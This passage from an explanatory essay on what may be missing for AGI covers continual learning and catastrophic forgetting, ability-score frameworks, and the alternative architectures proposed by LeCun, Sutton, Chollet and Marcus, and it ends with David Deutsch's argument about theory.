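Continual learning is the most detailed example of what it would take to fill one of these gaps. Researchers have known about the difficulty since at least 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to single-digit numbers, and then taught it to add two. After one pass through the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

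Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network stores many pieces of knowledge in the same parameters. Training on a new example changes every parameter whose adjustment would reduce the error on that example, even if older knowledge depends on that parameter. For example, a network with two parameters might compute w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, and have learned that the input (1, 0) should give 1, with w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. It must now learn that (1, 1) should give 0. It currently gives 1, and since both inputs are equal, gradient descent (the standard training method) lowers both parameters by the same amount until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. This corrects the new answer, but the old one falls from 1 to 0.5. The parameters 1 and −1 would have satisfied both examples, but training on the new example alone did not favour them.

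The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Training then has to reduce the errors on both, and in the two-parameter case it settles on 1 and −1. Developers of large models can do this because they keep much of their training data. But they have to choose which of trillions of words to repeat, and the repetition takes extra computation. If a system learned separately from each of millions of users, its developer would need that extra computation for each of them.

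Elastic weight consolidation, introduced by Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), doesn't need the old examples during new training. It protects each parameter in proportion to its importance for the old task by adding a penalty to the new training objective:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the error on the new task. θ_i is the current value of parameter i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of the old task. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the old task are to that parameter. The sum runs over all parameters, and λ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. The formula comes from treating the result of the old training as a prior belief about each parameter, a bell curve centred on θ*_i that is narrow where F_i is large. The negative logarithm of this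 curve is the squared penalty, apart from a constant.

In the two-parameter example, w2 was multiplied by zero and had no effect on the old answer, so its importance is 0. The importance of w1 is 1. The penalty therefore holds w1 near 1 and leaves w2 free to move to −1, which preserves both answers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that the method let one network learn several Atari games in sequence, though it scored lower than networks trained separately on each game.

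The method struggles when the old and new tasks need the same parameter to take different values. Suppose a single parameter must be 1 for the old task and 0 for the new one. If λ and F both equal 1, the best compromise is 0.5, which is wrong for both tasks. The penalty also protects outdated facts as firmly as useful ones. A model that learns about a change of government should replace part of what it knew, but the formula doesn't identify which part. As tasks accumulate, more parameters become important and fewer remain free to change.

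Newer methods limit the damage by controlling where or how a model changes. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues gave a model a large pool of memory slots and had it use only a few for each word. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots it used much more heavily for those facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89% after ordinary training on the new facts and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the model. It fell by 11% when they updated only the selected slots, for the same amount of new learning.

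*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, proposes a network whose parts update at different speeds. The fast parts adapt to the current text, while the slow ones change little and preserve older knowledge. Lin's and Behrouz's groups ran their experiments on models with roughly a billion parameters, far smaller than frontier systems.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher copy has a worked demonstration in its context. The student produces its own answers, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers, it changes less and forgets less than a model trained to copy someone else's text. In the paper's experiments, one model learned several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. That is still far from working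 for years while facts and tasks change. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that nobody had yet solved the problem of building a model that really changes over time.

### Whether contexts and notes can stand in for it

A system could instead keep everything it learns in its context or in files, without changing its parameters. Karpathy illustrated the difference by suggesting that a person builds up something like a context window during the day, and that the brain distils part of it into lasting changes during sleep. Current models start each session without that distillation.

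Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call the use of long contexts in place of memory a "capability contortion", a workaround that uses a strength to hide a weakness. They consider it computationally demanding, hard on the model's attention, and useless for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a context ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Even a million-token window would be full after twenty working days if an office worker read, heard and wrote 50,000 tokens a day.

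Engineers can work on both problems. Genewein and colleagues point to network designs whose computing needs grow only in proportion to the length of the text, and to retrieval systems that would give a model a practically unlimited, updateable store outside its parameters. They also note that some people use "continual learning" for any reuse of what a system has written down, including notes, proofs and software tools. People have accumulated much of their knowledge this way. Astra scored higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a better harness, which shows how much careful management of the context can improve a fixed model's performance.

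But those games are short. Notes can preserve a customer's preferences or a new accounting rule, but they are less suited to a skill that nobody can fully put into words, such as recognising which of a hundred promising experiments will probably fail. A note is also useful only if the system retrieves it at the right moment, and the system may need to understand already that the note is important to do so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the two approaches to converge. In an August 2025 interview quoted in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he suggested that developers might train a model to specialise in learning from its context, and might even update its parameters while it reads.

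### Scoring ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the gaps. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", excluding physical skills. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for up to 10 points out of 100.

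| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage come from tests of whether a system remembers things after a delay, such as the plot of a film from last weekend, an address from earlier in the day or a procedure agreed that week. In August 2026 the project's website, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether newer systems score above zero.

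Whether GPT-5's total of 57 puts it more than halfway to AGI depends on how the scores are averaged. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to equal weights because a system could gain 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90 but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

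Two hypothetical systems, each rated from 0 to 100 on the ten abilities, illustrate their warning. The first scores 90 on all ten, and the second scores 100 on nine and 0 on memory storage. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by ten, is 90 for both. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 90 for the first system but 0 for the second, because a single zero makes the product zero. If the second system's memory storage score rises from 0 to 1, its arithmetic mean rises only to 90.1, while its geometric mean rises to about 63.

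Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied both means to an earlier version of the GPT-5 results, which had a total of 58, and obtained a geometric mean of 16. The geometric mean would have been zero if he had not replaced the zero score with a tiny positive number. The choice of number matters. With the final scores, entering 0.0001 for memory gives about 15 and entering 1 gives about 39, although a system with either memory score would not remember anything useful. Fourati's own measure averages over a range of means from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. He finds it reassuring that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but his measure and the benchmark test different things, so their agreement may be chance.

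The choice between averages depends on whether a missing ability makes the others useless, which isn't a mathematical question. Strict averaging gives odd results for people. A deaf person, for example, would get zero for auditory processing and therefore zero overall. Henry Molaison lost most of his ability to form new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. He would score close to zero on several of the memory tests, yet his measured IQ remained above average, and he needed care for the rest of his life. A system with similar abilities might count as intelligent but couldn't do most jobs, so the importance of memory storage depends on which definition of AGI is used.

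Khoja and Hiscott used the scores in *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja helped write, to estimate how much work remains. They sorted the necessary advances into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" comparable to the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts comparable to the transformer. They concluded that only continual learning needs a breakthrough, probably a standard one.

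Their evidence that the other gaps would close was mostly rapid improvement between models. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, the score rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On a test of spatial memory, it rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. They thought hallucination (stating false information with confidence) looked tractable because Anthropic's models did it much less often than OpenAI's. Their case was weakest for intuitive physics. On Meta's IntPhys 2 test, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to raise that score too, but they didn't identify how. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028.

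### From a weak ability to a missing mechanism

All these lists name abilities, and engineers build mechanisms. A weak ability may not correspond to any single mechanism that is missing.

Models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the test-taker must find the rule behind a pattern of shapes. The models could find the rules but had trouble seeing the shapes, which made their reasoning look weak. When testers described the same puzzles in words, Khoja and Hiscott report, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. One improvement, better perception, might therefore raise the scores for reasoning, vision and spatial memory together.

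Two of Hassabis's gaps, long-term planning and consistency, may overlap in the same way. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step must succeed, and the system can't repair its mistakes. A system that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will finish only about 37% of the time, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time will finish about 90% of the time. An observer of the weaker system might conclude that it can't plan far ahead, when the cause is a small chance of error at each step. Sutskever's diagnosis of poor generalisation would combine more of the list, since it could explain why models need so many examples and why they fail on simple variants of problems they can solve.

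A single item on a list of missing pieces may also require several separate inventions. To learn on the job, a system must decide what is worth keeping, store it without damaging older knowledge, notice when an old fact has become false, and recall the right thing at the right time. Elastic weight consolidation addresses only the storage step. Continual learning alone could therefore require more than the one or two breakthroughs Hassabis estimates for his whole list, which also includes planning and creativity.

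A test of abilities also cannot always distinguish mechanisms. A system with a well-organised notebook could recall last week's film and follow the agreed procedure, and so earn points for long-term memory storage without changing its parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a contortion. But if the system passes every test and works well for months, their objection is no longer that an ability is missing.

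The lists are provisional as well, because people compile them by looking at where current systems fail. Lake and colleagues had little reason in 2017 to list consistency between hard and easy versions of a mathematics problem, since no system could solve the hard ones. Filling the gaps known in 2026 could expose others, in which case more than a few pieces are missing.

Supporters of this view can reply that a gap doesn't have to match a mechanism to be useful, as long as it is defined precisely enough for researchers to tell whether an attempt to fill it worked. Catastrophic forgetting is, because Lin and colleagues could measure how much a model had learned and lost, and show that one method caused far less forgetting than another. Comparing Raven's puzzles in words and pictures gave researchers a better idea of what caused a weak score. Aschenbrenner's complaint about hasty answers only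 described a fault, but it pointed towards reasoning at run time.

The reply is weaker for creativity. Hassabis's general-relativity test has a clear criterion for success, but almost every attempt would fail, and researchers could not learn from the failures whether they were getting closer or which part of the system to change.

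## The view that a different architecture is needed

Some researchers think a text predictor is the wrong foundation for general intelligence, even with memory or continual learning added. Four of them have proposed alternatives in some detail: Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025; Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning; François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need symbolic components.

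### LeCun's world models

LeCun starts from how little practice people need to learn a skill. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), he notes that an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours. Self-driving systems still fell short of human reliability even with enormous amounts of data from expert drivers, millions of simulated trials and hundreds of hand-programmed behaviours. He thinks the adolescent learns faster because she already has a world model, built mostly by watching. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery and that an aggressive driver may skid.

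LeCun gives two main reasons why larger language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence. The first is that they predict by assigning a probability to every item in a finite dictionary, which works for words but not for video. The number of possible greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 24,000 digits. Developers avoid this problem by generating pictures in pieces or in stages, but he thinks a system should discard unpredictable detail instead of trying to reproduce it.

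His second reason is that the models can do only very limited reasoning. In 2022 he thought it "essentially impossible" to give a model a goal on the fly. That now looks wrong, since people routinely give language-model agents a goal in a sentence and leave them to work towards it.

LeCun's own design has six modules: a configurator, perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor and short-term memory. VentureBeat illustrates the configurator with someone who needs to drive in a nail and has no hammer. A robot built to LeCun's design would handle its first action roughly as follows:

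1. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task. It sets perception to look for heavy, solid objects, and sets the cost module to favour ones the robot can reach and hold.
2. Perception turns the camera images into an estimate of the current state, s[0], in which a stone lies on the floor.
3. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
4. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
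5. The cost module gives each predicted state a number for "discomfort" and adds the numbers up. One part of the module is hard-wired and registers such things as damage or low battery. The other part, the critic, learns to forecast what the hard-wired part will register later.
6. The actor revises the sequence to reduce the total, going back to step 4 as often as necessary. It then carries out only the first action or first few, and the whole cycle starts again with a fresh look at the world.

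Short-term memory keeps track of the states and costs, and the critic later trains on these records.

Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the cost, and the actor can use this to revise its plan without trial and error. Suppose the robot's hand is 10 cm from the stone and the cost of each state is the distance squared. The actor starts with a plan of two 2 cm moves. The world model predicts distances of 8 and 6 cm, so the total cost is 64 + 36 = 100. A longer first move would reduce both distances, and the cost would fall at a rate of 2 × 8 + 2 × 6 = 28 per extra centimetre. A longer second move would reduce only the last distance, at a rate of 2 × 6 = 12. The actor therefore lengthens both moves, and the first one more.

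This kind of planning is slow, and the robot has only one world model to plan with. LeCun therefore adds a fast mode, in which a separate network learns to imitate the plans and produces an action directly, as an experienced driver does without planning each move.

### Prediction without pixels or words

LeCun wants the world model in step 4 to predict an abstract description of the next state rather than the next camera image, using what he calls a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder turns a stretch of video into a list of numbers, another does the same for the stretch that follows, and a predictor learns to compute the second list from the first. The encoders can leave out details that are hard to predict and don't matter. Meta AI points out that a driver needs to anticipate other cars but not the positions of individual leaves on the trees. If a car ahead might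 turn left or right, an extra variable lets the predictor produce both outcomes.

Training can produce a system whose two encoders always output the same numbers, which makes its predictions perfect but useless. Older methods prevented this by also showing the system many mismatched pairs, which becomes impractical when the encoders output long lists of numbers. LeCun prefers to add conditions to the training objective that force the lists to contain information about the video. VICReg, for example, requires each number to vary by at least a set amount across examples and keeps the numbers as independent of one another as possible.

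Stacking several JEPAs would allow predictions at different time scales. If a cook is making crêpes, a high-level model can predict that she will fetch flour and eggs, mix them and fry the batter. Only a low-level model can predict the exact path of her hand, and only a fraction of a second ahead. A planner could choose the high-level steps first and make each one a goal for the level below.

The configurator would choose those goals, but LeCun doesn't describe how, and he calls it the "most mysterious" part of his proposal. In 2022 he also left open whether a stacked JEPA could learn a hierarchy of concepts from video.

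Researchers have since built parts of the design. In 2025, Assran and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings, picking up and moving objects by planning towards a picture of the goal. This is good evidence that learning from video can reduce the amount of practice a robot needs, though the tasks were simple and a person supplied the goals.

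The newest results concern whether a JEPA learns the real causes behind its input or just convenient patterns. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes two preprints from May 2026. In one, David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero studied LeJEPA, a version that pushes its lists of numbers towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. They proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the hidden variables that produced the images, such as an object's position and velocity, up to a rotation. For example, it might store two mixtures of horizontal and vertical position instead of the positions themselves, which loses no information. They also proved that planning with the learned variables then gives the same actions as planning with the true ones.

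The conditions are demanding. The hidden variables must follow a Gaussian distribution, and the proof rules out every other distribution within the class of worlds it covers. Many variables don't fit, such as whether a door is open or shut. The training data must also cover the possible states fairly evenly. With pictures of a simulated two-jointed robot arm in evenly sampled positions, LeJEPA explained about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When the pictures came from an arm that was pursuing a goal, it never explained more than 50%.

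This is awkward for LeCun because his agent is meant to pursue goals, which would tend to make it collect the less useful kind of data. His 2022 paper mentions a possible remedy, a hard-wired drive such as curiosity that leads the agent into more varied situations. The other preprint presented a benchmark on which existing world models of this type were still brittle.

LeCun now pursues the idea at AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta. The company raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that a project starting from fundamental research would not have a product in three months. In The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun concedes that language models are "becoming really good at generating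 code" but insists that this won't lead to human-level intelligence. He gave no date for a first world model.

In July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). Outsiders can't yet compare language models with the alternative from his company, AMI. AMI had planned to release its code openly, but in September TechCrunch found AMI and its rivals secretive about their progress, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

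### Sutton and learning from experience

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation were the most effective "by a large margin". In a passage that Marcus (2020) quotes in *The Next Decade in AI*, Sutton wrote that researchers who built in their own knowledge of a subject tended to complicate their methods in ways that made the methods less able to benefit from computation. Supporters of scaling cite the essay because large language models have benefited so much from computation.

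Sutton draws the opposite conclusion. According to The Decoder, he thinks people build knowledge into current models when they design them, whereas the lesson favours systems that discover things for themselves. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a lecture in Singapore where he showed a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys. The infant was producing new knowledge by acting, which he thinks a model trained on human text cannot do. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested to Sutton that a system might start from a language model and then learn from experience, and the two disagreed sharply.

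The essay doesn't settle which of them is right. Pretraining is a general method, because nobody writes rules of grammar into the network. But the text it learns from records what people already know, and there is a limited amount of it. Go supports Sutton's view, since a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games beat it 100 to 0, though in Go the rules are exact and losing does no harm. Marcus objects that all of Sutton's examples come from such closed domains, and that learning from scratch would not have helped engineers improvise an air filter for the stranded crew of Apollo 13.

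Sutton's alternative began as a research programme. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) outlined in twelve stages what they hoped to do over the following five to ten years. Pilarski explains in his summary of the plan that agents should start as simple and general as possible and become complex only through long interaction with a complex world. The basic agent has four parts: perception, which keeps a summary of past experience; policies, which choose actions; value functions, which predict future reward; and a transition model, which predicts what actions will lead to.

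Most of these parts have a counterpart in LeCun's design, but Sutton doesn't think they are enough. In an MIT lecture reported by The Tech (2026), he said the world is too big for an agent to represent with a few fixed components. The agent needs abstractions, and since designers can't foresee which ones, it must keep creating them while it runs.

His proposal is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door until you reach it. MIT CSAIL, which hosted a talk on OaK, lists five steps by which the agent would create an abstraction. A household robot, for example, might start by creating a feature, "the light is on". It then sets itself the subproblem of making that feature true, and learns by practice to find and press the switch. Next, it learns a model predicting that after about ten seconds the light will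 be on and the robot will be standing by the wall. Finally, it uses that model to plan, so that when it has to find something in the dark it can consider "turn on the light" as a single step. New features can build on old ones, so the plans can become more abstract over time.

OaK also has a mechanism against forgetting. An ordinary learning step changes each weight (a parameter of the network) by

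w_i ← w_i − α_i × g_i

where g_i is the gradient, which measures how the error would change if the weight increased slightly, and α_i is the size of the step. In *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton gives every weight its own step size, and the agent learns these too. It does so by "online cross-validation", which roughly means treating each new experience as a test of whether earlier changes to the weight helped. Where large changes would have helped, the step size grows, and where they would have done harm, it shrinks. A weight that holds reliable old knowledge should end up with a small α_i, so new lessons hardly alter it.

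So far OaK is a design with some working parts. A blogger, galtay, who summarised Sutton's 2025 keynote on it, thought Sutton was explaining ideas he hadn't "totally worked out yet". Sutton has since set out to develop them with Khurram Javed at a new venture, Oak Lab, which they discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

In a 2022 paper, LeCun objects to relying on reward because a reward is a single number, while a second of video contains millions, so a system that learns only from reward needs a huge number of trials. This objection is weaker against OaK than against simpler kinds of reinforcement learning, since an OaK agent also learns to predict what happens. A harder problem for OaK is where the agent's early competence would come from. Evolution shaped the brain and body of the infant in Sutton's video over hundreds of millions of years, whereas his agent would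 start with almost nothing. Human text might give the agent a useful head start or get in its way, and finding out which would take experiments beyond board games.

### Chollet and the search for programs

Chollet thinks the industry confuses skill with intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. In simplified form, each task contributes

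V × G / (P + E)

to the total. V is the value of becoming good enough at the task, and G measures how much of the solution the training experience leaves the system to work out. P and E are the amounts of relevant information in its priors (what it knew at the start) and in its experience.

Suppose two systems become equally good at the same task, with the same V and G. Both had 5 units of prior knowledge, but the first had 5 units of experience and the second had 95. The first therefore scores ten times as high. Chollet would compare a language model trained on thousands of similar problems to the second system. But the formula is hard to apply to real models, because nobody can measure how much of the information in trillions of words of training data is relevant to a given task.

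Some critics accept only part of the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests based on the definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and notes that the definition doesn't require a system to set its own goals.

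Chollet proposes program synthesis as the mechanism, and in January 2025 he and Mike Knoop announced a company, Ndea, to develop it. Given a few examples of a task, a program synthesis system searches for a short program that turns every example input into the right output, then runs that program on a new input. For a puzzle made of coloured grids, the program might be "flip the grid, then turn the largest shape red". Two or three examples can be enough, because few short programs fit them all. A program that implements the correct rule also works on grids of any size.

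The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With 50 basic operations and a program of ten steps, there are 50^10 possibilities, or about a hundred million billion. Chollet wants a neural network to guide the search by predicting which operations are promising, much as a chess player considers only a few moves. If the network narrows the choice to three operations at each step, only 3^10 = 59,049 programs remain. But the search fails if the network leaves out an operation that the program needs. If each necessary operation has a 90% chance of being among the three, all ten are present only about 35% of the time. The system would also save useful pieces of program in a library, so later programs could be shorter.

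Language models have proved good at this kind of guidance. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each ARC puzzle, then selected among them by checking which reproduced the examples. This method solved about half of a public set of puzzles. That December, Chollet speculated that OpenAI's o3 worked by searching through chains of reasoning, which he described as programs in natural language. If so, reasoning models already use a loose version of his method, although their natural-language programs are not guaranteed to run correctly.

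Earlier in 2024, Chollet had been much more dismissive, saying that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention away from other approaches. Afifi-Sabet repeats the remark in an October 2026 article, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. But in 2026, when frontier models were scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra's results followed within months. By his own standard, a system built around a language model had made progress towards AGI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models are a dead end.

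### Marcus's hybrid

Marcus's 2020 paper is about "robust" intelligence, a more modest target than AGI. A robust system reliably applies what it knows to a wide range of problems, as people expect of an ordinary adult. Marcus thought the neural networks of the time lacked this robustness because they generalised well only to cases that resembled their training data.

Marcus's simplest example is a network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even ones such as 0010 and 1010. It then copies other even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it outputs 1110. The output unit for the last digit never had to produce a 1 during training, so it learned to produce 0 whatever the input. Adding layers doesn't fix this. A programmer would write f(x) = x, which works for every number because the variable x can stand for any of them. Marcus regards such operations on variables as the only known way to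 handle abstract knowledge reliably. The example applies less directly to transformers, which reuse the same parameters at every position in a text.

He proposed four steps towards robust AI:

- A hybrid architecture, in which neural networks learn from data and symbolic operations handle abstractions.
- Large-scale knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, such as the rule that if someone breaks a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape.
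- Reasoning that can draw conclusions from this knowledge in situations the system has never met.
- Cognitive models, meaning internal records of particular people and things that the system updates as events unfold.

Marcus illustrated the purpose of the last step by telling GPT-2 that he had dropped his clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them. When he asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". A system with a cognitive model would have recorded that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's, found no later event that moved them, and given that location. GPT-2 had learned only that the answer should be some kind of place. Later models handle such questions far better, but Marcus's broader claim was that systems without such internal models would remain unreliable in unfamiliar circumstances.

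He also pointed out that successful hybrids already existed. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves, and played worse with the networks alone. Google Search combined neural networks with a large store of facts in symbolic form.

Supporters of language models can reply that they have now built his hybrid, since models such as Astra write programs that ordinary software runs. Proof checkers such as Lean divide the work more strictly, because the model can propose any step but the checker accepts only those that follow by fixed rules. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for so large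 a claim, but if the report is right, a hybrid of this kind has done something far beyond what most people can do.

Marcus takes such systems as support for his position. In a July 2025 essay, "How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI", he argued that models had improved because developers let them use symbolic tools such as code interpreters. His 2020 paper also suggests that a hybrid architecture is only the first of four steps. A language model still has to translate a situation into code. If it records the clothes in the wrong place, the program will run correctly but give a wrong answer. A proof checker can't catch that mistake either, because it checks whether a conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the premises are true.

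If a language model with a code interpreter counts as a hybrid, some of the dispute is only about terminology, as it was with Rossi's proposal. Marcus and Aschenbrenner still disagree about whether the model's knowledge of the world can stay inside the network or needs an explicit form that other parts of the system can inspect and update.

### Rival ingredients or rival designs

All four researchers want a system that can work out what to do in a new situation by running or testing a model, whether a simulation, a learned option or a program. They disagree about what the system should start with, how it should learn and what its models should consist of.

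| | Built in at the start | Main source of learning | What it reasons with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Six modules and hard-wired drives | Observation, with some interaction | Predictions in a learned abstract representation |
| Sutton | As little as possible | The agent's own actions and rewards | Learned options and models of their results |
| Chollet | Basic concepts similar to people's | A few examples of each new task | Programs found by guided search |
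| Marcus | Symbolic operations and a large stock of knowledge | Data, combined with explicit knowledge | Symbols and explicit models of people and things |

If each researcher claims only that his own design would be sufficient, all four could be right, just as gliders, helicopters and balloons all fly. The differences between the designs therefore don't prove that nobody knows the ingredients.

Marcus thinks that AI without explicit internal models will never be robust, while Sutton thinks that building in human knowledge holds systems back in the long run. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Marcus also wants systems to acquire abstract knowledge for themselves. If an OaK agent learned that broken bottles leak, stored this as a general rule and used it to keep track of a particular bottle, it would have much of what Marcus asks for.

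LeCun and Marcus also disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. LeCun hopes to avoid symbols by treating reasoning as a search for the actions that minimize an objective function. But he accepts that some high-level decisions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, are discrete and may need the kind of search AlphaGo used. He leaves open whether his approach covers every form of human reasoning.

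The gaps inside the designs are stronger evidence that something is unknown. LeCun doesn't specify how the configurator picks subgoals. Sutton's agent must decide which of countless possible features are worth creating. Chollet needs a network to tell which operations matter in a puzzle unlike any it has seen, and Marcus needs a system to pick out the relevant facts from a vast store of knowledge. These may all be versions of the problem of finding the few possibilities worth considering when there are too many to check. If so, all four designs lack the same mechanism. Language models have a partial version of it, since they can often guess which program to write, but it is unclear how well they guess in situations unlike anything in their training data.

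## The view that nobody yet knows what general intelligence is made of

The four rival designs leave open how a system would find the few possibilities worth considering. Some researchers think this gap reflects a deeper problem: the field has no theory of general intelligence from which anyone could work out in advance whether a given system would have it. Without such a theory, nobody can check whether a list of missing abilities is complete. A higher benchmark score shows that a system has improved at the benchmark, but not that the same methods will reach AGI. (The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the opposite assumption the first-step fallacy.)

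Some people who hold this view argue only that nobody could recognise a path to AGI in advance, while others argue that present methods can't lead there.

### Deutsch and the problem of specifying creativity

In *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay for the magazine Aeon, the physicist David Deutsch argued that AGI is certainly possible and that the obstacle to it is philosophical. Its possibility follows from the universality of computation. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object to any desired accuracy, and brains are physical objects, so some program must have the abilities of a brain. This argument shows that the program exists, but not what it contains. Deutsch thought the field had made no progress towards finding it in six decades.

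Deutsch's main argument compares two requests to a programmer. A customer who wants a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit can state the correct output for every input, and any program that produces those outputs will do. But if the customer wants a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter, good enough for a scientific journal, they can't list the acceptable answers, because any explanation on the list would no longer be new. Deutsch concludes that programmers need a theory of how minds create explanations before they can write such a program.

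Deutsch thinks researchers have relied on the mistaken theory that people reach general truths by extrapolating from repeated experience. He had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with "19", yet he wasn't surprised when it changed to "20", because he understood how dates work. He prefers Karl Popper's account, in which people guess at explanations and then criticise them, but nobody knows how to program the guessing.

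The blog post *Why no AGI?* (Conscious Entities, 2015) agrees with Deutsch that programs lack creative thought but doubts that the universality of computation shows AGI is possible. It points out that purposes and meanings belong to a different level of description from physics. Deutsch could reply that a perfect simulation of a brain would behave as the brain does at every level.

The calendar example is weaker against modern systems, because a language model can also continue 1999 with 2000. Its training rewards it for learning the rule for counting. But that rule is an explanation people already had, and Deutsch wants to know where new ones come from.

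The argument about specification doesn't apply to every creative task either. Proof checkers such as Lean can test a proof nobody has seen before. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-generated proof that a forced version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Such a result can be new even though people specified the test for it. But nobody can write a similar checker for explanations of dark matter, or for general intelligence.

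Deutsch has also said that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI", according to a talk summary from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. But in his 2012 essay he allowed that only one idea might be missing. Hassabis thinks a similar number of breakthroughs are needed, but he can describe the abilities he expects them to provide.

### The argument that AGI is limited by theory

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) applies Deutsch's and Popper's ideas to neural networks. Thomas argues that a lack of theory, rather than of data or scale, holds back progress towards AGI, which he defines as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanations without limit.

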